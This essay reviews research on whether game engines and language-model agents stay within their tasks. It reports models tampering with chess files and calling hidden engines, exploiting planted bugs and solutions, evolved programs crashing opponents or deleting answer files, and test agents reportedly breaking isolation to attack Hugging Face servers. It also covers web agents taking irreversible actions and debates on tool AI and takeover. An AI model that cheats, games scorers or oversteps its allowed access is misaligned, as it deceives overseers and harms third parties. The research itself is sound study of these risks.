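The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in 37 per cent of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11 per cent, as López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. Only o1-preview won by tampering, in 6 per cent of its trials, so roughly one in six of its attempts worked.

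In some attempts, the models used a copy of Stockfish to choose their moves, and in others they overwrote the game's files. In one run, o1-preview distinguished beating the engine from beating it fairly in its written reasoning, then edited the stored position to give itself a decisive advantage, and the engine resigned. This was world-directed behaviour on a very small scale, because the model chose a command for its predicted effect on a file rather than a move for its effect on the board.

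GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tampered only after the researchers gave them hints. But the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview did not tamper without hints either, so reasoning at length was evidently not enough by itself to cause tampering.

### Was it cheating?

Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing* said that reasoning models "are learning to manipulate on their own". Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, thought this description of the experiment was wildly anthropomorphic. He objected to giving a model a task and then saying it cheated "when it solves that task given the moves available to it", and he counted rewriting the position among those moves.

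Bergstrom objects to the word but doesn't dispute how Palisade described the behaviour. His objection is also a good description of how the experiment differs from ordinary computer chess, because o1-preview could rewrite the position, which Stockfish has never been able to do.

López adds that nobody had properly told the models to make only legal moves. If they had broken such an instruction, he would call it a real failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make a system act on its creators' values. This is a fair criticism of the 2025 experiment, and later researchers have tested models with the instruction included.

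Another objection is that Stockfish was too strong to beat, so the models had no honest way to complete the task. Bondarenko and colleagues treated this as part of their finding. They concluded that reasoning models "may resort to hacking to solve difficult problems", which is narrower than claiming that the models cheat whenever they can. They also said that the world was not yet in the situation of the *Terminator* films, where an AI controls all military and civilian infrastructure, but they worried that companies would deploy AI faster than anyone could make it safe.

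The experiment also covered few models, and only two of them tampered without hints. By late 2026, there was evidence from many more.

### The models of 2026

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on ten kinds of task, each with a planted opportunity to cheat. In the board-game tasks, the agent plays chess or Go against another model and starts from a favourable position. This largely answers the complaint about unbeatable opponents. A configuration file shows how to reach a game engine, and the researchers count it as cheating if the agent calls that engine, but not if it only finds the file.

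| Agent | Maker | Cheating in board games | Average over ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 93% | 75% |
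| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 100% | 78% |

So agents can cheat even when their opponent is beatable. But consulting an engine is milder than rewriting the position, and these figures do not show how often the agents would have rewritten it. An agent's behavior in board games is also a poor guide to its behavior in other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine but cheated in every trial of several other tasks.

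The rates also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The figures above come from each maker's own harness. Phan and colleagues also ran some of the models in a general-purpose harness. There, GPT-6 Astra's rate in board games rose from 25 to 57.5 per cent and Muse Spark's from 50 to 94, while Kimi K3's fell from about 31 to 14. The rate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, rose from 0 to 26 per cent.

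The wording of the task can matter just as much. In September 2026 Dean Valentine published a chess test in which an agent plays Stockfish without knowing what its opponent is, and can reach a chess engine through a local connection. His prompt said that the test would measure the agent's ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues repeated the test with 20 games per condition. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90 per cent of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 per cent. When they changed only that sentence, to say that the test would measure "chess ability with other players", the rates dropped to 15 per cent and zero.

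Only the description of the task had changed. The opponent was still Stockfish, so an honest win was as unlikely as before. Phan and colleagues think the original sentence describes a task so obviously impossible that an agent cannot tell what the user expects. If they are right, some of the tampering in Palisade's experiment may have come from a reasonable reading of a strange request. But the new sentence changes both the apparent strength of the opponent and the apparent purpose of the test, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

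The researchers also added explicit reminders to their own chess task. With "Don't cheat!" at the end of the prompt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never called the engine, but Muse Spark still did so in 20 per cent of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87 per cent. By López's standard, that is an alignment failure in at least two current models. Across the benchmark, agents cheated in 75 per cent of the episodes in which they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested and in 62 per cent of the rest, though they may have been only playing along with what looked like a test.

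### When a model can only submit moves

Language models also play chess without access to a shell. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena with a three-day chess tournament. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* lists the eight entrants, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, one of the two models that had tampered in Palisade's trials.

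In such an event, a model's text counts only as a chess move. A model can still name an illegal move, but doing so can only lose it the game. The Spectator called the play woeful, though it noted that most games at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. DeepSeek R1 had the same goal as in Palisade's experiment, to win at chess, but it had no command that could change the stored position.

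The two settings also differ in the opponent, since the Kaggle entrants played one another and had a reasonable chance of winning honestly. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 language models that could only make moves, in more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes games between language models and Stockfish at reduced strength. On each turn, the model picks from a list of candidate moves taken from the engine's top 20. Five of the models finished in positions about as bad as those of a player choosing at random, although Stockfish was rated only 1320. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median final position was exactly even over 20 games against Stockfish at 2200, though the candidate list excluded the worst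 blunders.

Most of those models were losing badly, as o1-preview had been when it tampered, but they had nothing to tamper with, so they lost. We don't need an experiment to know that a program cannot use a command it does not have. Experiments can show how often models use commands that allow tampering when they are given them.

### Adding commands to a game

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built this comparison into their method. They start with an ordinary text-based game whose action set is $A$ and whose reward function is $R$. They then add a set $W$ of commands for listing, reading, moving and writing files in a simulated file system, so that the player chooses from

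$$A' = A \cup W,$$

while $R$ stays the same. The researchers plant four temptations in the files: the solution to a puzzle, a bug in the game's code, the opponent's instructions, and a file whose contents the opponent will read on every turn. Because they planted these themselves, their software can record automatically whether a player exploits one.

They tested 12 models on 21 games, and each model played five three-game series of each game. The figures below count the series in which a model used the exploit at least once, averaged over the models.

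| Exploit | Share of series |
|---|---|
| Using a bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Reading a hidden solution | 12.7% |
| Writing text into the opponent's input | 3.8% |

All 12 models used at least one of the four exploits. Their average rate across the four ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Trying to manipulate the opponent was the rarest exploit, and seven models never did it.

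For three puzzles, Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Most models exploited the files more often as the puzzles got harder. This may be because a harder puzzle lowers the probability $p$ that honest play succeeds. If tampering succeeds with probability $q$, an agent that always takes the option most likely to produce a recorded win will tamper whenever $q > p$.

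Real models follow this rule only loosely. About one in six of o1-preview's attempts to tamper succeeded, so $q$ was around 0.16, while its chance of beating Stockfish honestly was close to zero. An agent that knew these odds and followed the rule would have tampered in every trial, but o1-preview tried in only 37 per cent of them. Grok 4.7's record in *CheatBench* does fit the rule, because an engine's help improves the odds even from a favourable position.

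Here too, telling the models to follow the rules lowered the rate of exploitation, and explicitly forbidding hacking lowered it further, but not to zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini models even exploited the files less under that threat. Describing the opponent as very weak or very capable also made little difference. These results suggest that the new sentence in the chess prompt worked mainly by changing what the task seemed to be about, though these experiments used different games and models.

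In ten-game series of Wordle, models often played several games before they first read the hidden solution. Once a model did, it almost always did so again in later games. A short test may therefore underestimate how often an agent would tamper over a long period of work.

### An evolved program that crashed its opponents

The models in these experiments can read code and identify what files are for. In 1997, a much simpler program that could do neither won by interfering with its opponents' computers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, includes the story.

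Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of noughts and crosses, played to five in a row on an infinite board. Most students entered programs that searched ahead, but one entry was a neural network produced by digital evolution. This method makes many variants of a program with small random changes, scores each one, and builds the next generation from the best scorers.

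The network took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move. Its output units used an exponential function so that the coordinates could cover a wide range. An input of 3 to this function gives a coordinate of about 20, while an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million. Small changes to the network could therefore place a move extremely far from the other pieces.

Evolution soon favoured networks that made such a move immediately, because they won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the new square. A grid with 1.2 million squares on each side has more than a trillion squares, so the programs ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

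The network had no representation of memory or of the other programs, and it never predicted the crash, so it was not world-directed in the sense used for chess engines. Selection on results was enough to find the trick, because distant moves won games and selection did not depend on why they won.

The case also shows that limiting a program to moves may not keep it inside the game. This network could output only coordinates, but they had an effect outside the rules of noughts and crosses because the programs receiving them could not handle large numbers. An action set therefore includes an output's effects on the software that receives it. Stockfish can output only squares on an eight-by-eight board, and the programs it plays can handle all of them. Organisers of a chess event for language models similarly rely on software that reads a model's text safely.

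Lehman and colleagues also describe a case that looks more like Palisade's. Researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a correct answer stored in a file. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores although they still did not work. One of them had deleted the files with the correct answers, and the scoring program gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. Here, too, the extra command was available, and selection favored candidates that used it. Researchers sent in these stories because they were surprising, so they don't show how often evolution finds such tricks.

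### What the models already know

DeepSeek R1 with a shell and DeepSeek R1 limited to moves differ mainly in the actions available to them, though the opponent and the prompt also differ. The comparison therefore supports the view that restricting a chess player's outputs does much to keep it inside the game. It would not transfer directly to Stockfish, whose world model covers only chess. If programmers added a file command to Stockfish's list of moves, they would also have to write a rule for the command's effects. A language model has learned a rough model of files, programs and servers in training, so it needs only a shell to act outside the game.

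Evolution and reinforcement learning can make up for missing knowledge by trial and error, but only if the program finds the exploit during training and is rewarded for it. In Palisade's experiment, o1-preview could work out a way to win by using general knowledge and inspecting the files. Removing every exploit found in training would have stopped the noughts-and-crosses network, but might not stop a model that can devise a new one during the game.

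Newer models seem better at finding such opportunities. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, with three models from 2026 on four tasks that did not include chess. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted less often on those they found. Skill at exploring a computer can explain why the newer models found more clues, but not why they acted more often on the ones they found.

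However, knowledge and access alone do not determine whether a model will use a route to the engine. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both know a great deal about computers and both had such a route in the board games, but one never used it and the other always did, presumably because their makers trained them differently. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planned.

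## Language-model agents that search on real computers

The language models in the cheating tests had no separate tree search, but since 2024 researchers have added one to agents that use websites and desktop programs. These agents come close to the design recommended in the argument from chess engines, because a general-domain model supplies both the policy and the value function, and a fixed budget limits the search.

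### Tree search on copied websites

An ordinary web agent looks at a page, asks a language model for the next action, performs it and repeats. One early wrong click can ruin the whole attempt. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) let such an agent try several actions and go back. They tested it on WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks made of working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. A typical request is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000. The agent can click, type, scroll, open an address, or stop and answer.

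The agent keeps a queue of pages to examine and repeats four steps:

1. Go to the page with the highest priority by performing the actions that lead to it.
2. Ask a model to judge the page, and remember the page if its score is the best so far.
3. End the search if the score passes a set threshold or the agent has judged 20 pages.
4. Otherwise, if the page is not yet at the maximum depth of five, ask a model for possible next actions. Add the pages that the five likeliest actions lead to, with the current page's score as their priority.

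When the search ends, the agent goes to the best page it found and continues from there. To save computation, the researchers allowed it at most five actions per task.

In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o both proposed the actions and judged the pages. As the policy, it answered 20 times, and the search kept the five most frequent actions. As the value function, it gave 20 verdicts $y_j$ on each page, worth 1 if the agent had completed the task, 0.5 if it had not but seemed to be on the right track, and 0 otherwise. The page's value was the average:

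$$v = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} y_j.$$

If three verdicts were "complete", ten "on track" and seven "failure", the page would score $(3 + 5)/20 = 0.40$.

Five choices at each of five steps make 3,125 possible sequences, so a limit of 20 pages leaves most of the tree unexplored. The search still helped every model the researchers tried. The table shows two of them.

| Benchmark | Model proposing actions | Success without search | Success with search |
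|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 910 tasks | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena, 910 tasks | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena, 812 tasks | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena, 812 tasks | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

Humans complete 89 per cent of the tasks in VisualWebArena and 78 per cent in WebArena.

On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 24.5 per cent without search to 32 per cent with a budget of five pages and 37 per cent with 20. Koh and colleagues also had the agent attempt the whole task several times and kept the attempt that the judge scored highest. With this method the success rate levelled off at about 30 per cent, so being able to go back partway through a task helped more than extra attempts.

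Later agents do much better. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent scored 54.6 per cent on WebArena, also with GPT-4o. Two other tree-search agents using the same model, WebPilot and Branch-and-Browse, had scored 37.2 and 35.8 per cent. WebOperator took at most 20 steps per task, while the agent from 2024 could examine 20 pages in each search.

Search accounts for only a small part of this progress. On a subset of 155 tasks, WebOperator's basic agent, which proposed one action at a time and did not search, completed 47.7 per cent. Rejecting impossible actions and comparing several varied proposals raised this to 54.8 per cent. Adding a plain tree search then lowered it to 51.6 per cent, and the finished search raised it to 60 per cent. The drop was only five tasks, and the finished search beat the best result without search by only eight, so either difference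 could be partly luck.

### Searching by acting

Stockfish can evaluate a queen sacrifice without playing it. The agent that Koh and colleagues built has no model of how a website will respond, so it finds out what a button does by pressing it. To return to an earlier page, it resets the whole site and repeats the actions that led there. It doesn't rely on the browser's back button, which can lose text that the agent has already typed.

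Researchers can reset a copy of a website, but nobody can reset a live one. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a used bicycle. To compare the results of writing to three sellers, an agent that searches by acting has to write to all three. If it continues with the second seller, the other two still have its messages. It could also complete a purchase while it is still searching, since one of the 20 pages in its budget could be the purchase confirmation.

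MuZero's search could include illegal moves without harm because the move it finally played had to be legal. An agent that searches by acting has to take an action in order to consider it.

Koh and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They wrote that an agent in real use would have to avoid *destructive* actions, which irreversibly change a website, such as placing an order. They suggested training a classifier to recognise these actions, writing rules by hand for websites the designers know well, and building safety constraints into the value function. Those constraints would have to apply before the agent acts, because the search scores a page only after performing the action that leads to it.

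WebOperator allows destructive actions but tends to postpone them. Before acting, it flags as potentially destructive any press of the Enter key and any click on a button, unless the button's label suggests something harmless such as "search" or "back". After acting, it checks which type of request the browser sent to the website, because GET requests normally just fetch information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the action did change something, WebOperator discards every earlier branch and starts a new search tree from the current page.

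Before WebOperator returns to an earlier page, it also tries the return in a second browser tab. If the page no longer matches the stored copy, it cancels the return and leaves the main tab unchanged. WebOperator returned to an earlier page at least once in about 40 per cent of the tasks it completed.

Only about 37 per cent of the actions that WebOperator flagged in advance turned out to be destructive. These false alarms do little harm, since they mostly delay a harmless click. A missed destructive action matters more, because the second check detects it only after the change has happened. Dihan and colleagues accept that their rules may fail on complicated or unusual pages, but they describe the rehearsal as a backup that keeps the search safe even then. The rehearsal can keep the search from relying on a page that no longer exists, but it cannot recall a message or cancel an order.

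### Searching by prediction

A language model has read a great deal about websites, so it can often predict what a button will do. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, used such predictions in place of real clicks. Their system, WebDreamer, first asks a model for candidate actions and removes those that seem irrelevant. For each remaining action $a$ on the current page $o$, a model writes a short description of how the page would change. A judge scores the predicted result, using the same three verdicts as in the earlier tree search, and the agent performs only the action with the highest average score:

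$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; \text{score}(\text{sim}(o, a)).$$

In one example, the agent is looking for a disk in an online shop. It can open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. WebDreamer predicts the result of each action, scores "Electronics" highest at 0.8, and clicks it.

This is much closer to how a chess engine chooses a move, and it works on live websites. The table gives success rates for searching one action ahead with GPT-4o as the world model.

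| Benchmark | Tasks | No lookahead | WebDreamer | Tree search by acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copied sites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

The last column is empty for live sites because Gu and colleagues could not reset them. On the copied sites, prediction gave most of the benefit of real exploration in about a quarter of the time. A shopping task took 88 seconds on average without lookahead, 179 with WebDreamer and 786 with tree search. The samples are small, though, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks.

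#### How accurate the predictions are

Gu and colleagues also tested the predictions separately from the rest of the agent. They took 44 tasks with a known correct route and, at 141 points along these routes, compared the correct action with others that had led to failure, which gave 279 pairs. Using GPT-4o's predictions, the judge scored the correct action at least as high as the wrong one in 87 per cent of pairs. The correct action scored at least as high as every alternative at 81 per cent of the points, but it did so at every point in only 52 per cent of tasks.

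These figures count ties as correct, so they overstate how often the agent would have chosen the right action. They also show how quickly small errors add up. The tasks had about 3.2 test points each, and if errors at different points were independent, the share of tasks without any error would be about

$$0.81^{3.2} \approx 0.51,$$

close to the 52 per cent that the researchers measured.

Dreamer-7B, a smaller model trained on 3.1 million interactions with web pages, scored slightly higher on pairs and single points but no higher on whole tasks.

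WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it predicted two or three actions ahead instead of one, mainly because GPT-4o, which predicted the pages, invented helpful next actions that those pages did not offer. Every branch then seemed to lead to success, so the judge had little basis for choosing between them. MuZero's predictions also became less reliable with depth, but it had learned to make them from the game it was playing, whereas GPT-4o was predicting pages it might never have been trained on.

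#### Newer tests of prediction

Several later systems use the same idea. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Office agent that receives a predicted picture of the screen for each candidate action. The agent is told to use these pictures when it is uncertain. *R-WoM* (2025) adds tutorials to the prediction process and picks the action with the highest estimated reward.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested how much predictions contribute. In the comparisons below, a model always proposed three actions and a judge chose one, but the judge saw different information about the future. In the most favorable version, the judge saw real results instead of predictions. The researchers saved the state of a virtual computer, performed each candidate action, took a screenshot of the result and restored the computer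 before the judge chose.

The results below are for 360 desktop tasks, with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, no tutorials and at most 15 steps per task.

| What the judge saw | One action ahead | Two actions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer's predictions | 41.4% | 40.1% |
| R-WoM's predictions | 44.2% | 44.9% |
| Real screenshots | 44.7% | 48.0% |

With a judge that was shown nothing of the future, the success rate was 43.8 per cent. WebDreamer's method therefore brought no gain here, and even perfect foresight, in the form of real screenshots, added only about four points. When the agents also had a tutorial for each task, the screenshots made no significant difference. The strongest model in the study, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 71 per cent of the tasks with tutorials and up to 50 steps, and at most 72.3 per cent when the judge was also shown real screenshots. Both figures are far above WebOperator's,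 but the two benchmarks use different tasks and cannot be compared directly.

This partly conflicts with the earlier study, in which most of WebDreamer's benefit disappeared when Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and let the judge score the actions directly. Nguyen and colleagues studied desktop programs instead of websites and used newer models, which perhaps already consider a click's likely result when they judge it. But they tested only Qwen models, and a specially trained judge might use the same information better. They also cite a similar result from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), in which agents could choose at each step whether to simulate an action or execute it. Even a perfect simulator did not improve their performance.

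All these tests measured how many tasks an agent completed, not how many unwanted purchases or messages prediction prevented, which matters more for safety. Prediction removes one source of harm, since the agent can compare three sellers without writing to them. But it still performs the action it chooses, and if it clicks a button without predicting that the button places an order, it will place the order unintentionally. The overview *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes another use for a world model, as a verifier that screens or rewrites an action the agent has proposed. Such a check could be useful before an irreversible step even if it did not raise the success rate.

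### A model's verdict in place of a rule

In chess, the rules determine the final result, which can be used to correct a value function's mistakes. Most tasks on a website have no such rule. WebArena includes a program to check whether an agent has completed each task, but a person who asks an agent to find a good bicycle doesn't supply one.

Koh and colleagues measured what this costs by giving their search different value functions on the same 200 tasks.

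| Value function | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| One GPT-4o verdict per page | 28.5% |
| Average of 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| Average of 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own check | 43.5% |

Averaging removed much of the random variation in GPT-4o's judgement. The remaining gap of 6.5 points suggests that the model also made errors that averaging could not remove, like those KataGo's network made about rings of stones. Even with a perfect check, the agent failed more than half the tasks, so it must often have not proposed the right actions or used up its budget before finding them.

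Poor judgement was still the main problem in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the faults in 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had been given real screenshots of future states. The most common fault was misjudging whether the task was complete, which could make the agent stop too early. The next most common was misjudging progress, and the judge often chose actions that had already failed. Some of the labels may be wrong because a model assigned them, but they fit the finding that better information about the future hardly helped.

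KataGo could estimate that it was almost certain to win a game it was about to lose, but the rules of Go still determined the winner. A web agent, by contrast, usually decides for itself when it has finished. If its judge wrongly accepts a result, the agent gives that result as its final answer, and nobody may notice the error until, for example, an order doesn't arrive.

The verdict also leaves out side effects. In the 2024 system, the judge is instructed to assess whether the agent has done what the user wanted and, if not, whether it is on the right track, but not what else the agent has changed. A branch in which the agent messages three sellers before reaching the right bicycle could therefore score as high as a branch in which it sends a single message. Chess engines also ignore side effects, which is harmless because chess moves have none.

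The judge's input is also much more open than a chessboard. It includes text and pictures that strangers have put on a page, so a dishonest seller could write "order complete" on a page where nobody has ordered anything. If this raised the page's score, the search would favour that page. Predicting people's behaviour can also make the value more accurate, because whether a message to a seller succeeds depends on how the seller responds. Knowledge of people outside the game would not have helped AlphaZero in training, but an agent that buys things for people can use it in routine tasks.

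### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, and reports that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

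These agents are not known to have used explicit tree search, so we cannot tell from the incident whether limiting such a search would have restrained them. The incident is strong evidence, though, that general-domain models can become world-directed while working on an assigned task. These agents attacked the systems of a company that had no part in their test, whereas the models that tampered with a chess game changed files on the computer they were using.

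## What kept the engines inside the game

Stockfish has played billions of games on volunteers' computers and has never done anything except play chess in them. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with its game in more than a third of its trials. The two systems differ in so many ways that this contrast alone cannot show which difference mattered. The table compares seven cases on six features. "People modelled" means that the system can use predictions of people's behaviour to choose an output.

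| Case | What the search can represent | Action set | Source of the value | Search budget | People modelled | Behaviour outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | chess positions | legal moves | people wrote it | time on the clock | no | none |
| Stockfish | chess positions | legal moves and reports | people wrote it at first, now learned from search scores | time on the clock, or no set limit | no | none |
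| AlphaZero and KataGo | board positions | legal moves | results of self-play | from no search to 10 million visits | no | none |
| MuZero | hidden states learned from the task | legal moves, joystick actions or one compression setting | game results, rewards, measurements of a video | 800 simulations in board games, 50 in Atari | no | none |
| Cicero | the board one turn ahead and other players' orders | orders and free text | results of self-play | one turn, 1,000 sampled combinations | yes | none known, but it misled people within the game |
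| Reasoning models with a shell | no separate search, but anything they can describe in words | typed commands | no separate value function | no separate search | possible | some changed the game's files |
| Web agents with tree search | web pages, visited or predicted | clicks, typing, web addresses | a language model's verdicts | 20 pages in the 2024 system | possible | nobody measured it |

A few pairs of rows differ in only one or two features. Those pairs are the best evidence about what each feature contributes.

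### The budget and the learned value

Search budgets varied widely among the board-game programs, and none of the programs acted outside the game, which suggests that a small budget is not what confined them. The web agents have some of the smallest budgets in the table, yet they are the only systems in it whose search can send a message to a stranger while still comparing options.

That comparison is rough because a language model does far more computation to judge one web page than Stockfish does to score one position, so 20 pages is not a small budget in the same sense. Nobody has varied the search budget of a general model and counted how often it tampered with something. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a limit would restrain a system that can act outside a game.

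A learned value function makes no visible difference either, as Stockfish's switch to a neural network showed.

The labels used to train the value matter more. AlphaZero's labels came from the rules of the game, so training on them did not reward learning about the outside world. Cicero also had rule-based labels, but its search still modeled people because it also used a separate network that imitated human players. Determining what a program can take into account therefore requires examining every part that feeds its search.

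### A search that contains only Go

Eigil Rischel argued in a forum post that no amount of computing power would make AlphaGo Zero turn the world into computers to play better Go, even if a strategy for doing so existed, such as manipulating people with cleverly chosen moves. Training repeatedly makes the network imitate a tree search that contains only the rules of Go. The process therefore tends towards perfect play rather than towards moves that would improve later play, for example by persuading someone to buy more processors. The program has no means of learning that people exist or that it runs on a computer.

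A perfect search makes the point exact. Let $T(s,m)$ be the position that follows when a player makes move $m$ in position $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the true value of $s$ for the player to move. Then

$$V(s) = \max_{m \in M(s)} \big[-V(T(s,m))\big],$$

and the rules fix the value of every finished game. All the terms on the right come from the rules. More computing power can bring a program's estimate closer to $V(s)$, but it cannot add an engineer or a power supply to the equation.

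Rischel's argument relies entirely on the closed domain, not on the budget. It also relies on an unstated assumption that the software running the training games applies the rules correctly. The evolved noughts-and-crosses program had no knowledge of computers, but it learned to crash them because a crash counted as a win. If a bug had recorded a win for AlphaGo Zero whenever it played some odd sequence of moves, self-play could have found that sequence in the same way. AlphaGo Zero could still only have chosen points on the board, so the bug would probably have done no more than ruin the training run.

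He added that he was not arguing against the possibility of dangerous general AI. A reader agreed with him about Go but thought danger could come from the program's model of the world. The reader considered it safe to search a tree for the best move, but dangerous to look for the best move given that a man in the next room hates computers and will switch this one off. The reader thought it even worse to look for the best move given that more computing power would help and that people would try to prevent the program from getting it. The task is Go in all three cases, but in the last two the program also has facts about the machine, its operators or its resources.

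A reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky similarly distinguished a chess program, which has a fixed algorithm and a fixed, narrow picture of the world, from a system that carries out long research, generates new ideas and writes programs to test them. The reader thought the second would be much more effective and potentially much riskier.

This plausibly explains how planned interference becomes possible, but a broad model is not enough to produce it. A Go program whose model included the man next door would still have little power to stop him if it could only place stones. It could perhaps get him to stay and watch by prolonging an interesting game.

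### What the program can output

The model and the action set vary separately in the earlier cases, which makes it possible to compare them.

| | Model covers only the game | Model extends beyond the game |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs can affect only the game** | Stockfish and AlphaZero: no interference | DeepSeek R1 in the Kaggle chess tournament: no interference |
| **Outputs can affect other software** | evolved noughts-and-crosses program: crashed its opponents | DeepSeek R1 with a shell: tried to tamper in 11 per cent of trials |

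In this small set, interference follows the bottom row, however much the program knew about computers.

A restricted action set is therefore the most dependable protection in these cases, at least where the software receiving the outputs can handle all of them safely. A general model is also least likely to keep this protection, because most work requires more than choosing moves in a game. Limiting the model to text does not restore it, because text can act through its effect on people, which a chess move can do much less. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) repeats a reader's example in which someone asks an advisory program for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that the disease is incurable and will soon be fatal. The patient gives up and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost. The program only displayed a sentence, but if it scored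 answers by their predicted results, that sentence scored well because of what it led the patient to do.

### Skalse's two kinds of optimizer

Some writers think the engines' good record can transfer to more capable systems, because powerful search does not by itself lead a program to act on the world. Joar Skalse makes a version of this case in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). In one sense, an optimizer is a program that solves a formal problem, such as a SAT solver, which looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. In the other sense, it is something that reliably pushes its environment in a certain direction, as people do.

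A system can run an optimisation algorithm without steering its environment, or the reverse. If someone connects a solver's output to the controls of a simulated world, there is usually no reason to expect the solver to push that world towards any particular state. A simple learning agent that looks up its actions in a table comes to steer its environment, although it runs no optimisation algorithm.

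Skalse directs this at a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a tool AI that plans its own search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might then find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. In Skalse's view, Bostrom doesn't explain how the first kind of optimizer becomes the second. A program can become much better at solving problems without starting to choose its outputs for their effects on its surroundings.

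Chess engines support Skalse on this, since they have gained hundreds of Elo points without getting any closer to acquiring hardware. But an engine is also an optimizer in his second sense, because it reliably pushes its environment towards checkmate, though that environment is only a chessboard. For a general model, then, the contents of its environment matter more than which kind of optimizer it is.

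A reader of Skalse's post illustrated this with a SAT solver. If somebody could write the workings of the world as a logical formula and ask an extremely powerful solver for actions that would achieve some goal, the solver would look like the second kind of optimizer. Yet it could use the same algorithm that schedules exams, with the same limit on running time, and all of the danger would come from the formula. When asked about a solver that found such a plan but did not carry it out, the reader said it was closer to the first kind, much as Karnofsky would have done.

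#### Every computation is physical

One objection to Skalse is that his first kind of optimizer exists only on paper, because any real solver is a physical machine that draws current and warms the room. A critic in the discussion argued that every program that solves a formal problem therefore also optimizes its environment, and that engineers have merely put guardrails around it. The critic worried about what would happen if the guardrails failed.

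Skalse had anticipated this and asked readers to compare two computers. One solves a certain class of mathematical problems very quickly. The other solves the same problems and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. Both are physical, but they plainly differ, and power doesn't explain the difference, since the first might be the better solver. Another reader added that heating a room is not optimizing it, because a system optimizes its environment only if it systematically brings about a particular state there.

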